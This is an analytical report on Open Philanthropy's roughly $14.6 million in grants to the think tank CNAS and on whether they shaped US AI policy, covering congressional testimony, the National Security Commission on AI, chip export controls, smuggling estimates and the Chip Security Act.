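# The influence on US AI policy of Open Philanthropy's funding of CNAS

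## What did Open Philanthropy pay CNAS to do, and how can its influence be judged?

Since 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker based in San Francisco, has awarded about $14.6 million to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works on defence and foreign policy. About $13.7 million of that was for work on artificial intelligence. Over the same years the US government set up a national commission on AI, restricted the sale of advanced chips to China and began to debate how to stop smugglers from evading the restrictions. People at CNAS took part in all of these debates. Listing the payments is only a first step in judging whether Open Philanthropy's money changed the outcome.

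Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), two months before its first grant to CNAS. Open Philanthropy typically investigates and recommends a grant and Good Ventures pays it, so the same award appears on both organisations' websites. Open Philanthropy had directed more than $4 billion by the time it renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) said it changed the name because it was increasingly working for several large donors instead of mainly one. All its known grants to CNAS predate the change.

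Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy, both former Pentagon officials, founded CNAS in 2007. Flournoy ran policy at the Defense Department from 2009 to 2012 and now chairs the CNAS board. CNAS describes itself as bipartisan. It has 45 to 50 full-time staff and seven research programmes, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Its audience is officials, congressional staff and people who expect to become either.

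### The grants

Open Philanthropy's first grant to CNAS, $260,000 in August 2017, funded work by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy who sat on CNAS's board. He had drafted a manuscript on the dangers of new technology, including AI, and the grant paid for him to revise and publish it, hold a workshop and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. Open Philanthropy broadly shared his worry about accidents with sophisticated technology, and thought him "a particularly good person to spread this type of message" among national security officials. The result was *Technology Roulette*, a report on managing the risk of losing control of advanced technology. Open Philanthropy renewed the grant in September 2018 so that Danzig could take the same ideas to more US officials and to security leaders abroad. Tax filings in ProPublica's *Center For New American Security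 Inc* show that CNAS paid him $240,000 in fiscal 2019 and $190,000 in fiscal 2020, after paying him nothing in 2018. The timing suggests that the renewal covered much of this.

| Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | $260,000 | Danzig's outreach on technological risk |
| September 2018 | $400,352 | Renewal and expansion of Danzig's outreach |
| Undated | $24,350 | Planning grant to explore projects on AI governance |
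| October 2020 | $116,744 | Paul Scharre's projects on AI and security |
| March 2021 | $250,000 | Report on the lessons of COVID-19 |
| September 2021 | $101,187 | Working group on militarised AI, over 18 months |
| July 2022 | $5,149,398 | AI policy and governance, over three years |
| June 2025 | $8,324,325 | AI policy and governance, over three years |
| **Total** | **$14,626,356** | |

The last two awards come to $13,473,723, or 92 per cent of the total. Open Philanthropy originally set the 2022 award at $4,816,710 and added $332,688 in April 2024. Good Ventures' published list of AI grants confirms that the larger of the two awards dates from June 2025. The COVID-19 report belongs to a separate biosecurity programme and has no bearing on AI policy.

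The small grants are much easier to follow than the large ones because each is tied to a named person or a definite product. Open Philanthropy funded the 2021 working group, for instance, to bring together technical and policy experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe to look for confidence-building measures, the steps by which rival states lower the risk that one misreads the other and starts a conflict. Open Philanthropy publicly describes the purpose of the two large awards only as "work related to artificial intelligence policy and governance", which would cover almost anything CNAS chose to do on the subject. One has to turn to CNAS's own account to learn what the $13.5 million was for.

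### The CNAS AI project

A month after the 2022 award, CNAS (2022) launched a multi-year project on "Artificial Intelligence Safety and Stability" and named Open Philanthropy as its funder. Its premise was that AI systems are powerful but brittle, and that armed forces were adopting them anyway. The project covered how to foresee and prevent catastrophic AI failures, the Defense Department's procedures for ensuring that its AI is safe and secure, and compute governance, which means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring the chips and data centres it needs. Five of CNAS's seven research programmes contributed staff.

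The project has since become "AI Security and Stability". Good Ventures already used the new name for the June 2025 grant, so the change came no later than that. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* describes five lines of work:

- risks from advanced AI in areas such as cyber operations, biological weapons and nuclear stability, together with the risk that people lose control of AI agents;
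- compute governance, now with the stated aim of preserving American advantage and leverage;
- safe and trustworthy military AI;
- how China makes decisions about AI and stability;
- the use of US economic tools to shape where AI spreads and who develops it.

The change from "Safety" to "Security" in the project's title is weak evidence of a shift in its work, since Britain's AI Safety Institute made the same change in 2025 and the CNAS project still covers misaligned AI and loss of control. The project's content is better evidence. The 2022 launch announcement referred to "nations" in general and did not mention China, but competition with China now features in most of the project, including CNAS's reports on chips and chip smuggling. This shift matters for judging influence because Open Philanthropy entered the field out of concern about accidents and catastrophe, and is now paying for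 a good deal of work on economic rivalry.

### CNAS's other money

Good Ventures paid CNAS $1,533,869 in 2023 and $1,918,660 in 2024 for AI policy and governance, according to Grantable's profile *Center for a New American Security Inc*, which draws on foundations' tax returns. CNAS took in $14.4 million in fiscal year 2023 and $14.1 million in fiscal year 2024, so Good Ventures supplied roughly 11 per cent of its income in the first year and 14 per cent in the second, though the two organisations' accounting years may not line up exactly.

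The real share for 2024 was probably higher. InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security* lists a gift of $332,688 that year from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages charitable accounts for wealthy donors. Open Philanthropy raised its grant by exactly that amount in April 2024. If this was the same money, the share rises to 16 per cent. The 2025 award averages $2.8 million a year, about a fifth of what CNAS spent in fiscal 2024.

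CNAS's income rose from $11.5 million in fiscal 2021 to $18.7 million in fiscal 2022, which closed about two months after the July 2022 award. Its spending rose much less, from $8.7 million to $10.8 million. Much of the increase in income is probably the Open Philanthropy pledge, since American charities generally record a multi-year pledge as income in the year the donor makes it. CNAS then spent the pledge over the following three years.

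The rest of CNAS's money comes from a wide range of donors, many with interests in defence and technology policy. InfluenceWatch, a project of the conservative Capital Research Center, reproduces CNAS's list of supporters for fiscal 2020. Four donors gave $500,000 or more: the arms maker Northrop Grumman, the State Department, and the Smith Richardson and Quadrivium foundations. Google, Microsoft and Facebook each gave between $100,000 and $249,999. Palantir, Amazon Web Services, the chip designer Qualcomm and the Semiconductor Industry Association each gave in the next band down. The chip industry was therefore funding CNAS before Open Philanthropy's large grants began. Chip companies stand to lose sales when Washington tightens its export controls, the Commerce Department's rules on which goods companies may sell abroad and to whom.

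The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, tracks such gifts. Its Think Tank Funding Tracker shows that CNAS has received at least $8.1 million from Pentagon contractors, $4.9 million from the US government and $3.2 million from foreign governments since 2019. Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* gives a 2024 figure of $1.42 million from contractors, the second-highest among think tanks that disclose their donors. Good Ventures alone paid CNAS more than the contractors' listed total that year, though the institute's totals are minimums.

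Other organizations also fund CNAS's work on AI, so a CNAS paper on AI may have been written without Open Philanthropy's money. Founders Pledge's *Center for a New American Security's project on threat detection and response* describes a $156,770 grant for a study of how the US government could detect and respond to dangerous AI. Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth, had earlier paid for work on an international agreement about incidents with autonomous systems. In June 2024 the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a large foundation, renewed its support for CNAS's research on quantum technology and AI. Carnegie Corporation's *Center for a New American Security* also mentions unofficial talks with Chinese and Russian experts on military AI.

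### From think tank to policy

CNAS says that it does not lobby, but it can still do a good deal to influence policy. Under tax law, nonpartisan research that ends in a recommendation does not generally count as lobbying, and neither does testimony that a committee has requested in writing.

Published reports are the most visible route to influence, because they have a date and an author, and a congressional aide can copy a recommendation from one into a bill. Donors know that reports can influence policy. In 2016 CNAS received $250,000 for a study of drone exports, and Flournoy, then its chief executive, sent the proposal to the ambassador of the United Arab Emirates to ask whether it was what he had in mind. The ambassador later praised the study as likely to "help push the debate in the right direction". Responsible Statecraft's *Weapons makers, foreign states lavish $32 million on US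 think tanks* recounts the exchange, drawing on reporting by the Intercept.

Private briefings may matter as much, but they are far harder to trace. Open Philanthropy openly paid for Danzig's speeches to intelligence officials, which were briefings of this sort, but it is hard to establish what his listeners did afterwards. Testimony is easier to study because witnesses invited by a congressional committee submit written statements and answer questions on the record.

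People who move from CNAS into government are another possible channel of influence. A month after President Biden took office, Responsible Statecraft's *American primacy on the menu for big industry donors at CNAS* (2021) counted at least 16 former CNAS affiliates in his administration, including Avril Haines, who went from CNAS's board to become Director of National Intelligence. CNAS encourages its staff to advise presidential campaigns in their own time and calls this "core to the Center's impact since its inception". Founders Pledge chose CNAS partly because its former staff had moved into senior security posts. But those 16 people had left CNAS before the July 2022 grant, so the large awards cannot have funded their training or helped place them in office. At most, the awards funded research that friendly former colleagues might then read.

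### Four tests

Since a think tank can reach policy in so many ways, it is tempting to treat any resemblance between a CNAS paper and a later law as proof of influence. Four questions help to resist this:

1. Did the grant pay for the work?
2. Did the work come before the policy?
3. Does the policy show a trace of the work?
4. Would the policy have come anyway?

A grant deserves credit for a policy if the answer to the first three is yes and the answer to the last is no.

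A grant often pays for only part of the work on a paper. *Technology Roulette* existed in draft before Open Philanthropy spent anything on it, so the grant can be credited with its revision, publication and promotion but hardly with its ideas. A listing on the AI project's web page is not enough to show that Open Philanthropy funded a work, because the page includes a paper on AI and international stability from January 2021, a year and a half before the project began, and a Netflix documentary in which CNAS experts appear. An acknowledgement of the funder in the report itself is much better evidence.

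Whether CNAS's work came early enough to influence a policy depends on when officials made their decision, which may be months before they announced it. Evidence of that influence can be a citation, a distinctive phrase or number, or a legislator who names the source of a bill. Broad agreement between a policy and CNAS's recommendations is weak evidence, because many people in Washington wanted to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military, and most of them had never taken a grant from Open Philanthropy.

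It is hardest to establish whether the policy would have been adopted without the grant. Earlier drafts, rival proposals and officials' recollections help. The answer also depends on what Open Philanthropy would otherwise have done with the money. In June 2025, the month of its largest award to CNAS, it gave $2.8 million to GovAI, a research institute that also works on AI governance. If CNAS had turned the money down, another grantee might have brought some of the same ideas to Washington. In that case, Open Philanthropy would have had influence and CNAS very little.

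A report can pass the first three tests without having influenced policy. Suppose that a foundation pays a think tank for a report, which in March recommends that cloud companies check the identity of any foreign customer who rents more than 10,000 AI chips. In September the Commerce Department issues a rule with the same threshold and cites the report in a footnote. The report passes the tests of payment, timing and trace. But officials had written the rule, including the threshold, the previous autumn after an intelligence warning, and the report's author had heard the number from them. They cited the report because it was a convenient public source. The rule would have appeared in September without the report, so the report fails the fourth test. If the officials' draft had said 20,000 chips and the report had persuaded them to halve the number, the foundation could fairly take credit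 for the lower threshold, but still not for the rule.

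## Did the grants put CNAS's views before Congress and the National Security Commission on AI?

Paul Scharre, now CNAS's executive vice president, testified to Congress before Open Philanthropy first paid for his work. He appeared before the Senate Armed Services Committee in November 2015 and one of its subcommittees in March 2017, and CNAS received its first grant from Open Philanthropy that August. His standing as a witness owed much to his time at the Pentagon, where, according to CNAS's *Paul Scharre*, he led the working group that drafted the Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons.

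In *Disruptive Change in Warfare* (2015), Scharre told senators that machine intelligence was "brittle", able to beat people at narrow tasks but bad at adapting to new ones. CNAS launched its AI project on much the same premise in 2022, so Open Philanthropy was backing an idea that Scharre had put to Congress seven years earlier. His *Adapting the Force to Emerging Challenges* (2017) was about the armed forces' slowness to modernise.

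### What Scharre asked Congress for

On 30 January 2018 Scharre told the House Armed Services Committee that the US military was not ready for the threats it faced. In *Readying the U.S. Military for Future Warfare* (2018), he blamed slow procurement, old programmes that were too hard to cancel, and resistance within the services to using uncrewed aircraft in combat. He asked for more submarines, B-21 bombers at the fastest possible rate, and a stealthy drone that could hunt mobile missile launchers. His statement ended with 27 investment priorities, two of which mentioned AI. One was to use AI to sift data for human analysts, and the other listed it with directed-energy weapons as a technology worth developing.

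Scharre next appeared before Congress on 19 October 2023, 15 months after CNAS received the first of its two large grants. A House Armed Services subcommittee wanted outside opinions on Replicator, a Pentagon programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Scharre (2023), in *Obstacles and Opportunities for Transformative Change*, called the programme necessary because the United States had too few ships and aircraft for a war with China. He pointed to Ukraine, which was losing 10,000 drones a month and replacing them with cheap commercial ones. He wanted senior officials to force the programme through the Pentagon's bureaucracy, and Congress to support them. His written statement did not discuss the safety of military AI, although it was one of the CNAS AI project's subjects and the hearing was an obvious place to raise it.

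Scharre testified before the full Senate Armed Services Committee on 12 March 2024. In his statement, *Preserving U.S. Military Advantage Amid Rapid Technological Change*, Scharre (2024) said that the Pentagon's share of the world's research and development spending had fallen from 36 per cent in 1960 to 3 per cent. He argued that even tripling the Pentagon's research budget would leave 90 per cent of innovation outside the defence sector, so the Pentagon had to get better at buying what companies had already invented. He asked Congress to help it move fast, work with unfamiliar suppliers and take risks. The statement did not discuss catastrophic AI failures or the regulation of AI companies.

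CNAS published his report on exactly that subject, *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, the next day (CNAS 2024). In it, Scharre (2024) thanked Open Philanthropy for making the work possible. He wrote in both documents that the computation used to train leading AI systems had grown ten-billionfold since 2010 and was doubling every six months. He used this statistic in arguing for early regulation in the report, and in the Senate to argue that the Pentagon should adopt the technology faster. His reading list for the senators included an older CNAS report on defence technology and his own 2023 testimony, but not the new report.

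This is partly because committees choose the subjects of their hearings, and the armed services committees mostly choose weapons and procurement. The grants may also have raised Scharre's profile, though he had no trouble getting invitations without them. Still, neither of these two statements mentions Open Philanthropy's main worry, which a spokesman it was paying would probably have raised.

Members of Congress would not have learned of the funding from the statements either. House rules required witnesses to disclose their organisation's federal contracts and payments from foreign governments, as Scharre noted in 2018, but the rules did not cover foundation grants. His 2023 and 2024 statements link to CNAS's list of donors but do not name any.

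Jacob Stokes, a China specialist at CNAS, gave testimony closer to the AI project's agenda in February 2024, when he spoke about Chinese military AI to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

### The case for licensing AI companies

Scharre made his arguments about dangerous AI mostly in print. Four months before the Replicator hearing, he wrote in *AI's Gatekeepers Aren't Prepared for What's Coming* (Foreign Policy, 2023) that the leading models "are not safe and no one knows how to reliably make them safe".

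Scharre (2024) made his clearest proposal for licensing in a September 2024 magazine article, *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think*. He noted that governments have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling uranium and plutonium. He thought they could control AI in the same way through advanced chips, because companies need tens of thousands of them to train a leading model, and only factories in Taiwan make them, using technology from Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. Under his proposal, governments would let only authorised data-centre operators acquire these chips in large numbers, and only licensed AI companies could use the computing power needed to train the most capable models. The three countries that supply the technology would allow chip sales only to states with similar rules.

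The funded report contains much of the technical case for regulating AI through computing power, and also describes a serious difficulty with it. In October 2023 President Biden had ordered companies to notify the government of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, roughly five times the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4. But because algorithms improve, the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every 2.3 years. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁸ operations to train in 2028 would take 10²⁶ within five years. If regulators raise the threshold to keep up with the best models, new models with the dangerous capabilities of earlier ones will escape regulation, but leaving it unchanged will give regulators more developers to supervise every year.

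Scharre thought a fixed threshold would work for a while, because a training run of that size would still cost tens of millions of dollars through the 2020s. He also wanted controls on the models themselves, including export controls, because restricting chips would slow the spread of capabilities but not stop it.

In July 2023, CNAS researchers asked the government directly for binding rules on AI in *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"* (Fist, Depp and Withers, 2023), which answered a White House call for advice. They presented the CNAS AI project as the background to their work. They urged Congress to create a regulator with power to enforce minimum standards for "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They also wanted the government to track the data centres capable of training such models. That summer, CNAS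 held workshops on how to design such rules with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), according to CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*.

The submission is the best example of people on the funded project asking Washington for something Open Philanthropy would be expected to want. Two months later, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework that included licences for advanced models, Lawfare reported. But the senators had a more prominent source for the idea in Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In May 2023 he had called for government regulation, including a licensing agency, before the subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired and on which Hawley was the senior Republican. The next day, Boise State Public Radio (2023) carried an interview with Scharre about what effective rules would look like. Licensing was already on the senators'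 agenda when CNAS wrote to the White House, and Scharre's magazine article came a year after their framework.

Congress has still not passed a licensing law. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary evaluations of frontier models up to 30 days before release and, as War on the Rocks noted, disclaimed mandatory licensing. He had withdrawn a more ambitious draft, according to the Hoover Institution. But that month his administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's most powerful models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published by ARI, an advocacy group that favours regulation, calls this "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme".

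Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026) counted it among three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. The bill only loosely resembles Scharre's plan, which would instead control which companies could get the computing power to train such a model.

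### Tim Fist's testimony

Tim Fist, the first author of the 2023 submission, testified about DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, to a House Science subcommittee on 8 April 2025. By then he had left CNAS's staff to direct emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, though he remained an adjunct at CNAS. In *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (2025), he gave only his Institute title and said that many of his recommendations came from the Institute's advice to the White House. Six of his 40 footnotes cite the Institute's publications, and one cites a December 2024 CNAS paper on chip security that he co-wrote.

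Fist asked for prizes for American open-source models, highly secure data centres, and a research effort as ambitious as the Human Genome Project into the inner workings of AI models. He also wanted a government team that could assess foreign models before they surprised Washington. He did not repeat his 2023 call for a regulator. He now argued that testing models before release was probably not enough, because developers elsewhere would soon publish models with the same dangerous abilities. He preferred that American companies warn the government about new abilities and use their models to find and patch vulnerable software.

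CNAS deserves very little credit for this. Open Philanthropy deserves more, because it paid for the CNAS project that Fist drew on in 2023 and then supported the Institute for Progress, which he joined. Helping a specialist stay in Washington policy work probably mattered more than a single footnote, but no one can say what Fist would have done without that support.

### The National Security Commission on AI

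Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to advise on AI and national security. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. Its vice chair, Robert Work, had been chief executive of CNAS from 2013 until he became Deputy Secretary of Defense in 2014, and he returned to CNAS as a senior fellow in 2017. In January 2014 he and Shawn Brimley wrote a CNAS report on robotic warfare, *20YY*, and Scharre later ran the CNAS initiative of the same name. When Work gave a speech in November 2015 on combining human soldiers with intelligent machines, Scharre explained the idea to the press in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming* (2015). Scharre had recommended much the same combination to the Senate that week.

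CNAS also launched its own task force on AI and national security in March 2018, five months before Congress created the commission. Robert Work and Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, led the task force and later became two of the NSCAI's 15 members.

Open Philanthropy's money had little to do with these strong links. Before the commission delivered its final report in March 2021, Open Philanthropy had given CNAS about $800,000 for work on AI and technological risk, more than four-fifths of it for Danzig's outreach. Scharre's grant came only five months before the report, and the first of the large awards came 16 months after it. Only the small, undated planning grant might have helped the task force.

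The commission's recommendations also show little sign of CNAS's influence. CNAS's *The American AI Century*, published in December 2019 with a foreword by Work, called for the federal government to spend $25 billion a year on AI research by 2025. The commission recommended $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research by 2026. Both wanted much more spending, but so did most people writing about competition with China at the time.

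The commission's advice on nuclear weapons matched CNAS's more closely. In January 2021 Scharre and Michael Horowitz published a CNAS paper on AI and international stability that proposed strict human control over nuclear launch decisions. Two months later the commission urged the United States to affirm that only people could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. But the commissioners described human authorisation as existing American policy, and they had nearly finished their work by January. The recommendation is therefore unlikely to have depended on the paper, even if Scharre's grant helped to pay for it.

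The case for Danzig's influence is somewhat stronger. His funded outreach began in 2017, and the commission's final report devoted a good deal of space to making AI systems reliable. He may have made some of the report's readers more receptive. Work's position, the task force and the case for spending more on AI would all have existed without him.

If Open Philanthropy's money shaped the commission's advice, it more likely did so through Jason Matheny, one of the commissioners, than through CNAS. Matheny founded CSET in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, nearly 70 times what CNAS had received for this kind of work before the commission's final report.

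## Did CNAS ideas enter export controls and chip-security bills?

CNAS's papers on chips make specific proposals, and one includes draft regulatory text, so they are easier to compare with policy than Scharre's testimony is. Several of the proposals resemble measures that the White House or Congress took up, but in most of these cases another group had already published the idea or a member of Congress had already put it in a bill.

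The CNAS AI project had little influence on the rules that later measures build on. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, then made versions with slower connections between chips for Chinese customers, and in October 2023 Commerce restricted those too. Open Philanthropy made its first large grant to CNAS three months before the 2022 rule, probably too late to affect that rule.

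Other groups had also published work on the subject before CNAS. The NSCAI recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in March 2021, and in June 2022 CSET published *Silicon Twist*, a study of the Chinese military's access to AI chips. If Open Philanthropy's money helped bring about the 2022 rule, it more likely did so through CSET than through CNAS. Tarun Chhabra, a former CSET senior fellow, was running technology policy at the National Security Council at the time.

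### What CNAS proposed

CNAS's chip papers were mostly about enforcement. The first, *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, came out in October 2023, the same month as the second rule. Tim Fist wrote it with Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank. They estimated a 50% chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips into China in 2024, and they proposed a registry of exported chips and their owners. Grunewald and a colleague had suggested a registry in a study for IAPS earlier in October 2023.

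*Secure, Governable Chips*, a more ambitious paper by Onni Aarne, Fist and Caleb Withers, followed in January 2024. It explored how chips themselves could enforce the rules. For instance, a chip might need a new digital licence periodically to keep running at full speed, so a smuggled one would eventually lose much of its value. In December 2024 Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri published a primer on technology for securing the chip supply chain. It covered, among other topics, location verification, which is any method of checking that an exported chip is where its buyer says it is.

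Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad without importing any chips. In December 2023 Fist argued that cloud companies should check the identity of customers who use more than a set amount of computing power. *Lawmakers Hear Support for Expanding Authority to Control China's Access* (Baksh, 2023) reports that Fist thought such checks would show whether Chinese developers were using American cloud services and help detect links with military intelligence. He contrasted CNAS's "surgical" approach with that of people who wanted to cut China off from chips and cloud services altogether.

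In June 2025, Grunewald and Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, 11 times their earlier figure. Those chips would have supplied about a tenth of the computing power that China acquired that year for training AI.

The estimate is very uncertain, with a stated plausible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips. There were few confirmed cases, so the estimate comes from a model based on press reports and online advertisements. The model assumes that between 38 and 150 sellers in China each moved between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. The geometric means of those ranges, about 75 sellers and 130 chips each, give about 117,000 chips a year. The model also includes a 20 per cent chance that smugglers were running cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia as fronts, which raises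 the total. The result depends heavily on monthly sales per seller, for which the highest assumed figure is nearly 60 times the lowest.

Grunewald and Fist made six recommendations:

- chip companies should investigate their buyers more thoroughly;
- exporters and later owners should notify the Commerce Department when large batches of chips change hands or move abroad;
- chip designers should add location verification;
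- Commerce and the intelligence agencies should set up a joint team on smuggling;
- Congress should reward whistleblowers and let private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf;
- Congress should raise the budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, from $191 million to $313 million.

Three of these supported proposals that predated the paper. The White House had already requested the $313 million, and bills on location verification and whistleblower rewards were before Congress. The paper gave supporters of these proposals evidence and technical detail.

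Open Philanthropy clearly funded the paper by Grunewald and Fist, who thanked it for making the work possible. Neither was on CNAS's staff at the time, as Grunewald was still at IAPS and Fist had left for the Institute for Progress. The evidence that Open Philanthropy funded the earlier papers is weaker. CNAS lists *Secure, Governable Chips* among the AI project's publications, but not the papers of October 2023 and December 2024.

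### How location verification works

Grunewald and Fist favoured a method that works because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a message. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,500 km away, because light takes 10 milliseconds to cover that distance and back. In optical fibre, where light travels about a third more slowly, the limit is about 1,000 km.

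Suppose the server is in Singapore and the buyer has promised to keep the chip in Kuala Lumpur, some 300 km away. The chip can easily reply within 10 milliseconds. If smugglers have taken it to Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, about 1,900 km from the server, even a signal moving at the speed of light would need nearly 13 milliseconds for the round trip. The smugglers can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but they cannot speed it up.

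The check is much harder to use near the Chinese border. Hanoi is only about 150 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within about a millisecond to rule China out. Smugglers could also defeat the check by extracting the chip's secret key and installing it in a device close to the server. Grunewald and Fist thought designers could add the check to existing chips through a firmware update. They stressed that it would reveal only a chip's rough location and none of its owner's data.

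### How the proposals compare with policy

| CNAS proposal | Closest policy | Which came first | Resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures against smuggling, October 2023 | Chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023 | The 2022 rule; the second came out the same month as the paper | Weak: the rules mainly set which chips need a licence |
| Registry of exported chips, October 2023 | Power to keep a record of chips, in the July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act | CNAS | Close in purpose |
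| Checks on large cloud customers, December 2023 | Executive order of October 2023; rule on remote use, November 2026 | The order came before, the rule after | Close to the order; the rule requires licences |
| Controls built into chips, January 2024 | Chip Security Act, May 2025 | CNAS | Weak: later drafts did not require the strongest controls |
| Location verification, December 2024 and June 2025 | Chip Security Act, May 2025; AI Action Plan, July 2025 | The first paper came before the bill, the second after | Close |
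| Joint team with intelligence agencies, June 2025 | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | CNAS, by a month | Close |
| Rewards for whistleblowers, June 2025 | Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, April 2025 | The bill | Close, because CNAS's authors were endorsing the bill |

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed officials to explore location verification for advanced chips. It also called for a new effort by the Commerce Department and intelligence officials to enforce chip controls worldwide, much as Grunewald and Fist had recommended a month earlier. But the White House had collected public advice on the plan by March, so their June paper came late in the process. Fist's other employer, the Institute for Progress, had sent its own advice and is at least as likely a source.

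CNAS can claim even less credit for the whistleblower bill, because Senator Mike Rounds introduced it two months before Grunewald and Fist endorsed it. The Senate passed the bill in May 2026.

Fist was also responding to government policy when he made his argument about the cloud, as President Biden had already ordered checks on some cloud customers. The Commerce Department went further on 19 November 2026, when it began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's "BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access..." (November 2026). Fist had described customer checks as a useful first step towards such controls, but the rule came three years after his remarks and followed a change of president.

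The evidence that CNAS came first is stronger for the registry. Grunewald and Fist noted that Senator Mitt Romney mentioned a similar idea at a hearing in April 2024, six months after their first paper, but they did not claim that he got it from them.

### The Chip Security Act

The best candidate for CNAS influence is the Chip Security Act. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 15 May 2025 with Bill Foster, a Democrat, and six other members (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a Senate version earlier that month. The original bill would have required location verification on restricted AI chips within six months. CNAS's December 2024 primer came out early enough to have influenced it, but the June 2025 paper did not.

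The June paper could still have affected later drafts. U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a revised text dated 15 July 2025, lists "ping-based location verification through a trusted, landmark server" among several acceptable security measures. Grunewald and Fist had written of pings to "trusted landmark servers" the month before. This is the closest match in wording between a CNAS chip paper and the bill, and a congressional aide may well have had a copy of the paper. But engineers who work on locating computers have long called a reference server a "landmark", so the drafters could have taken the phrase from many other places.

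A version that Huizenga drafted in August 2025 as an amendment to another bill suggests the opposite. Like the July text, it would let the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. In U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), an unresolved drafting note beside this power reads, "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" Grunewald and Fist had published draft regulatory text that answered this in detail, down to the serial number of each chip and the address of its new owner, so whoever wrote the note does not seem to have been working from their text.

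Neither draft names CNAS, nor did the bill's leading supporters when it cleared committee. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga credits the administration's technical assistance and feedback from industry. He and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's China committee, both present the bill as a way to carry out the AI Action Plan. Moolenaar's committee also linked the bill to its own investigation of DeepSeek, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House Panel Passes Chip Security Act to Curb Semiconductor Smuggling*. Members of Congress have good reason to credit a president of their own party and their own investigations before a think tank, so their silence does not rule out CNAS's influence, but the evidence for it is limited to similar ideas and one similar phrase.

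As the bill advanced, it also moved away from what CNAS had proposed, and the July draft kept little of the stronger technology that *Secure, Governable Chips* explored. The draft let companies comply through periodic audits or, in some cases, an American company's certification that it still controlled the chips. It gave Commerce a year instead of six months to impose the requirement. It also said that nothing in the bill directed the department to require a "kill switch" or location verification built into the hardware.

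The committee's final text kept the choice of methods. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) describes the possible measures as on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers, so Commerce could carry out the law without using pings. The office puts the cost to the government at $12 million through 2031. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) points out that the text calls for "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones, which would give smugglers time to move evidence before inspectors arrived.

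The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026. The official action line, reproduced in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, records a vote of 42 to 0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote.

By July 2026 legislators were trying to add the bill and two other measures to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. One of these, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other, the MATCH Act, would press allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three. His was the last approval negotiators needed, according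 to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. As of 5 December Congress had not passed the package.

### The industry's objections

Chip companies have objected that tracking is untested. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that includes Nvidia, argued that the three measures could make American companies less competitive and complicate export controls. A former congressional staff member quoted in The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026) considered Nvidia the biggest opponent of the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act.

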